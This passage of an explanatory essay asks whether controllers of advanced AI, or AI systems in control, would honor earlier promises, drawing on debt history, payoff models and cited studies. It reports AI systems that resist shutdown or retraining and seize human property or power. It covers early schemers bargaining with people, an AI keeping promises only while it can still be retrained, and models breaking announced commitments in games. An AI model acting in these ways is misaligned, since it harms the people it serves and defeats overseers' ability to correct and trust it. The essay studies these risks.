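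A controller might also fear its own successor. It could lose power in an election or a coup, or lose its technical lead, and it would then want its successor to honor its share. Suppose a controller can take all 10,000 units or keep a pledge to split them evenly. Its utility is the base-10 logarithm of the units it holds, and it has a 20 percent chance of losing power later. If it breaks the pledge, losing power will leave it with 1 unit, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 4, or 3.2. If it keeps the pledge, its successor may let it keep its 5,000 units or leave it with 1. The controller does better by keeping the pledge if it thinks its successor would respect its share at least a third of the time.

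This argument depends on the successor following the controller's example, as Jefferson did when he kept paying the debts Hamilton had arranged. But Jefferson wanted to borrow, and a later controller of AI might not. The argument also gives a controller a reason to make sure it never has a successor, and having none would also release it from the pledge.

Some debtors may have had moral reasons for paying, and these might matter more for AI than they did for debt. In 1790 and 1953, governments had to raise taxes or find scarce foreign currency to pay. A controller whose resources grew from 10 units to 10,000 could give away a tenth and still have 900 times what it started with. Even a weak preference for keeping its word might be enough to make it honor a pledge of that size, but probably not a pledge to split evenly with a rival it feared.

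### Ways to bind a controller in advance

Few of these incentives would remain once one party had a decisive lead, so most proposed remedies are meant to prevent such a lead or to bind the parties before one of them has it.

Forethought first suggests that rival powers grow in step, each ready to retaliate if the other pulls ahead. The threat works only while future cooperation is worth more than cheating now, as with a borrower that fears losing its credit, and a breakthrough could reverse that. The arrangement therefore depends on no single step being decisive and on each side being able to see what the other is doing. Nuclear arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections, and one of them limited missile defenses so that both sides stayed vulnerable. Software improvements are harder to count than missile sites, and Forethought worries that a power could build up the decisive technology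 in secret.

The powers could also agree for only 20 years at a time, dividing the resources likely to be useful in that period and promising to negotiate again. This limits the harm from a mistake, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years for a similar reason. But a power that has pulled ahead when talks resume can demand a larger share. Both sides would foresee this and might race to get ahead as the date approached, which the deal was supposed to prevent.

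Each side could also build the terms into AI systems that it can't overrule. Such a system could punish the other side's violations automatically, or damage its own side's capabilities if its own leaders broke the deal. A controller facing these penalties would no longer have an r of zero. But each side has to be able to check what the other's system will do. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that advanced AI may be as hard to read as a human brain. Even if inspectors could understand a system completely, its owner might have changed something elsewhere before they arrived. Leskelä also notes that better commitment devices make threats more credible, so the technology that secures a fair division could help one side extort an unfair one.

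Rivals could instead build a joint enforcer, which Forethought imagines as an impartial military run by AI and strong enough to deter either power from breaking the deal. Past proposals for a world police force failed partly because whoever captured it would have won everything. AI might in principle be harder to corrupt than generals, but both powers would have to trust a system that nobody had tested against an opponent this strong. Leskelä considers a body that would only verify promises, but it might need far more computing power than the systems it checks and could cost more than the parties gain from cooperating.

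The powers might also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy, so that each depended on the other. This most resembles what led new governments to honor inherited debts, because each side would hold something the other needs. They would have to merge these functions early, since a power that is already ahead has little reason to make itself dependent.

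A proposal known as law-following AI would constrain the agents that carry out a controller's orders. A company or state can act only through agents, and AI agents built simply to serve their owner might help it evade its contracts. Suppose two companies agree to split their profits. One could have its AI earn money through a hidden subsidiary and send checks directly to its shareholders, so that no profit appeared in its accounts. Under the proposal, both companies would use only AI that refused to break the law, and a neutral inspector would check this. Each would instruct its agents to treat the agreement as binding on them. Neither could use AI against the other in court unless the other had equal access to it.

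This would make fraud harder, and it would deny a controller the obedient staff it needs to defy a court. But a company could train another agent in secret, so the inspector faces the same problem as in any other scheme. The law may also permit what the pledge forbids. In English law a company can often break a contract and pay damages, so an AI that followed the law might advise its owner to do so when the damages were small. A government in control could repeal the law first, and its agents would then obey the new one.

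## Would an AI system in control keep promises made earlier?

The controller of advanced AI could also be an AI system. It would inherit older claims, including people's land and shares, their contracts, and promises made by or to weaker AI systems. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could probably refuse all of these claims. Some writers expect it to honor them anyway, because it would want to keep trading with people or would need secure property of its own.

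### Trade as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should give advanced AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. Today an AI belongs to the company that built it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company gains by shutting it down or retraining it, and the AI gains by resisting. Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict with the following payoffs.

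| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. A treaty can't solve this, because a war would leave no court to enforce it.

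But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If both sides deliver, each gains 3. Without courts, a side that took the other's goods and gave nothing back would gain 5. With courts, it would have to pay damages and would gain only 2, so it does better to deliver.

Each side gains only 3 from a trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, but a war can happen only once and trade can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then rather trade than fight. Similarly, in the simplest theory of sovereign debt, a government repays because future loans are worth more to it than one default.

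As with debt, the result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more trades, but no number of trades is enough if the two sides discount the future too heavily. If each side values the next trade at a fraction p of this one, trading forever is worth 3 / (1 − p), which is more than 5,000 only if p is above 0.9994. Two sides that traded every day could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer peace, but if they traded once a year, they could discount it by only 0.06 percent.

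The trade must also have no known end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If both sides knew that humans would have nothing left to sell after a certain date, each would want to attack shortly before that date, and then even earlier to strike before the other did. Lenders have the same problem with a country that will soon stop needing loans.

Even when trade is worth more than war, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If future trade is worth 5,100 to a side, it should attack when it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 9 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83 percent. Contract rights therefore make peace possible in the model but don't guarantee it.

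Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Israelis and Palestinians can hurt each other, and the same is true of the humans and AIs in their model, which covers only AIs of "moderate" power that might lose a war. In Filan's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agreed that the argument changes for an AI with nothing to fear from humans. Such an AI would keep the peace only if trade with humans was worth more to it than everything it could take from them.

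Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for a long time, even if AIs become better at every task. Suppose an AI earns $10,000 an hour from research and could clean a server room in an hour, while a person would need ten. The AI gains by hiring the person at any total wage below $10,000. This comparative advantage explains why an AI might employ people, but not why it would let them keep their property. People need land, food and energy, and if the AI could earn more by using those resources to run copies of itself, it would gain more by taking them than by hiring their owner.

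### Fear of being next

A different argument doesn't depend on AIs wanting anything from humans. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, notes that the other 49 American states don't seize Alaskans' property, worth about $1 trillion, although they could amend the Constitution to make this legal and would win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. Assadi's historical example is the Bolshevik government, which repudiated the Tsar's bonds and also seized industry and farm produce. By Assadi's account, industrial output fell by 80 percent, although a civil war was going on at the same time.

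AIs that owned property would have the same worry, because if AIs had robbed humans, stronger AIs might also rob weaker ones. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a social contract with AIs, similarly argues that legal rights would protect AIs from each other as well as from people.

How strong this fear must be to deter AIs from seizing human property depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own 5 percent of the world's wealth, and AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each AI becomes about 5 percent richer. But it loses on average if the precedent adds more than 5 percentage points to its chance of later losing everything. If humans owned half of the world's wealth, the precedent would have to add more than 50 points. On Assadi's argument, then, human property becomes safer as it shrinks relative to what AIs own.

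The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related case for giving AIs a stake in existing law. If AIs outcompete people at all work, people will live on investments and taxes, which will be worthless unless AIs keep obeying the law. Patel thinks humans start with a lot of leverage because they own the chips, factories and power contracts. An AI that left to build its own civilization in a desert would grow more slowly than rivals that rented what they needed from humans.

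Patel compares AIs to American workers with six-figure incomes, who give up roughly 20 percent of their pay to support the old. They do this because it is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating, not out of love for pensioners. They might leave if the tax were 99 percent or if they had no right to work, so Patel wants people to tax AIs moderately and honor contracts with them. A reader objected that groups that lose all their economic power, such as the European aristocracy, rarely keep their political power. Pensioners also have votes, and most workers expect to become pensioners.

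### Rules that leave humans out

AIs could respect property in general and still make an exception for humans. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the host, Filan, suggested that they might protect only the property of those who do useful work. Assadi answered that today's most advanced AI will one day be obsolete too. If there are weak, medium and strong AIs, the weak ones will see what happens to useless humans and expect the same once they can no longer compete. Filan replied that upgrades might keep AIs from becoming obsolete, and that software is probably easier to upgrade than a human brain.

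Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), doubt that AIs would see the treatment of humans as a precedent for how AIs treat each other. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, points out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen concludes that he is a thief. AIs could likewise steal from humans and still trust each other. They might not have to guess which AIs were trustworthy, because they could inspect each other's minds or jointly build a new AI to enforce their agreements. The supplement compares human ownership of a world full of superintelligences to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. It is easy to predict that the people there would eventually take over, though hard to say when.

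Assadi expects AIs to have more trouble coordinating than this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. AIs would therefore still need simple rules, and a rule that protects every owner is among the simplest.

The two sides also draw different lessons from the treatment of Native Americans. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the treaties that European colonizers broke once Native Americans could no longer resist. Assadi argues that President Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers and the wars with them became more costly. But breaking its word to the Cherokees did not stop Jackson's government from keeping its word to its creditors. It paid off the entire federal debt in the same decade.

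Governments in the debt cases also treated creditors they would need again better than others, as the American Congress did in 1790, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Favoring some creditors is harder when they hold the same bonds as the rest, so AIs would have more trouble robbing only humans if AIs and humans owned shares in the same companies. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest if AIs enter the economy gradually and mix with people there, and weakest if a separate society of AIs suddenly confronts humanity.

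Assadi accepts that the argument fails completely if one AI can do without everyone else. Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", one that needs no new chips, at 5 to 10 percent, because past progress has relied on adding chips and data. Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to predict whether one AI will dominate. They add that several AIs might merge or build a single successor, so the existence of many AIs today would not guarantee that there will be many later.

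### Shares, contracts and galaxies

Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) calls it a failure of imagination to expect shares in AI companies to make their owners rich enough to buy planets or even galaxies. Lermen argues that property rights are entries in government databases and last only while someone powerful enforces them. Even an AI that nominally respected these rights could talk people into signing everything away. *Dos Capital* quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to showing the sea a crayon note that claims ownership of it.

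Lermen also doubts that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that companies aren't trying to build such an AI, and instead train models to follow a written specification that tells them to serve users and obey the law. If that training still works on a superintelligence, policymakers could ask it for advice, and money might keep its value because the people in charge are rich and nobody has time to replace the system. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander is also skeptical that AI will level inequality, since companies would have to tell it to use its own moral judgment.

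Lermen answered that companies wrote these specifications for chatbots, and that a model trained to follow one in ordinary conversations may not follow it when it could take over. Another commenter worried that a company might train its AI to serve the company at everyone else's expense. Alexander and Lermen disagree more about who would be in control than about property. In Alexander's scenario, people still direct the AI, so shareholders would depend on the states and companies giving the orders. Both agree that people would keep nothing if the AI pursued its own goals.

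### Promises that people cannot check

Suppose a company has built an AI that could grow into a superintelligence, while a reckless rival is two months from building one that would destroy both the company and its AI. The company's AI offers to give humanity a large part of the universe later if the company lets it grow now. Both sides would gain from the deal, but *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that the company should refuse.

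One reason to doubt that an AI in control would keep its earlier promises is that it probably wouldn't value honor for its own sake. People often keep promises even when they could safely break them. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution gave humans a general dislike of cheating because that was simpler than an instinct to cheat only when it was advantageous. They doubt that training an AI would happen to produce the same dislike. If it produced something similar, they expect the mature AI to satisfy that preference in some strange way that didn't benefit people. The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its promises, because nobody could punish it for breaking them.

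Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if companies have trained them to talk like honorable people. But they regard the superintelligence as a different person, much as an adult doesn't feel bound by promises made at age four. It would inherit the weaker AI's promises as a new government inherits debts. Their prediction about its values is hard to test, though, and even a weak preference for honesty could be enough for it to keep a small pledge.

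Their argument about verification holds even if some AIs are honest. They compare the company to a used-car buyer. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so he should buy only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. But sellers who notice that he can't tell the difference will offer him broken cars. Similarly, an AI's sincere promise sounds just like a false one. Making a sacrifice to show sincerity doesn't help much either, because a dishonest AI that stood to gain the whole world would match any sacrifice it could.

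Two parties that could read each other's minds would not have this problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, showed this in 2014 with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. If two prisoners both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both inform on each other, each serves three. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. The standard advice is to inform, because they meet only once and so can't retaliate later.

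The researchers replaced the prisoners with computer programs that could read each other's code. One program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will stay silent. If it finds one, it stays silent, and otherwise it informs. FairBot therefore informs when it meets a program that always informs, because no such proof exists, and stays silent when it meets one that is always silent, because the proof is easy.

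Two FairBots will both stay silent, even though each first needs proof that the other will. Let C be the statement that both stay silent. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove that if a proof of C exists, then C is true, because both programs would find the proof and act on it. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C. So the proof exists, and both FairBots find it. If someone secretly rewrote one of them to inform, the other would find no proof and would inform too.

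A related program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with FairBot-like opponents but informs on some that would stay silent whatever it did. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are in the same position as the opponents it informs on. If people would release an AI without knowing what it would later do, it gains nothing by keeping its promise. To change that, they would have to understand a young AI well enough to predict how the superintelligence it became would decide, which nobody can do. Two superintelligences might be able to predict each other's decisions, so the same technique could help AIs make binding deals that exclude humans.

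### Paying AIs while they are weak

People can also make promises to AIs. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers offering a reward to an AI with unwanted goals if it cooperates instead of trying to take over. A powerful AI might ignore the offer, so Redwood Research focuses on early, weaker AIs.

Suppose an AI values every extra resource equally. It has a chance w of seizing everything if it tries and gets nothing if it fails. It also believes that people will keep their side of a deal with probability b. It accepts a share s of the world's resources only if

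b × s > w.

If b is 50 percent, people have to offer more than 2 percent when w is 1 percent, and more than 40 percent when w is 20 percent. When w is 60 percent, even offering everything isn't enough. Doubt about whether people will keep their promise raises the amount they have to offer, just as doubt about repayment raises the interest a government has to offer. If the AI were certain that people would keep their promise, the first two offers could be half as large.

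An AI has good reason to doubt human promises. Under current law it can't sue, and Salib notes that a company could empty a digital wallet that its AI had filled. In 2024 some users promised ChatGPT $2,000 for better answers with no intention of paying, a practice that Yudkowsky and Soares condemn. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that people can visibly complete soon, so that the AI doesn't have to trust a long-term commitment. But while a quick payment gives the AI a reason to cooperate now, it doesn't give it a reason to keep its own promises later.

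### Experiments on whether models keep their word

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six single-round games. In one game, four players have five tokens each and choose how many to put into a pool, which grows by half before the players divide it equally. If all four put in five tokens, each ends up with 7.5. A player who announces five but puts in nothing ends up with about 10.6 if the other three each put in five.

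The models did not do what they had announced in 56.6 percent of scenarios. Rates ranged from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. When models could gain by breaking their word, they did so in 38 percent of cases if the gain came at others' expense, and in 73 percent if it did not hurt the group. Most models usually gave no sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

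These rates are weak evidence about the models' honesty. The researchers prompted the models to maximize their payout and wrote the announcements for them, so a model that broke its "promise" was often just following instructions.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), by much the same team, three models wrote their own announcements while playing six games for ten rounds each. Every model first made a private plan, then announced an action, then acted. In the games with the most deception, the models had already planned to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke. A model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so its record in one game was a poor guide to its behavior in the next. Some models treated announcements as binding and lost out to models that did not.

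Other failures have less to do with greed. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) examined group chats, where only the person who received a promise should be able to cancel it. Larger models and those that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could, while smaller ones kept promises even after the right person had released them. Telling the models the rule fixed much of this. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studied agents that promise things they cannot do, for example because they will no longer be running when the time comes. Such an agent, like a bankrupt government, may fail to keep its promise even if it intends to.

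None of these models could escape its developers' control, and none had anything to gain beyond points in a game or a finished task. A superintelligence would be a different system with far more to gain by breaking its promises. Better results would not show that it would keep them either, because an AI that meant to break its promises later would have good reason to keep them while people could still retrain it.
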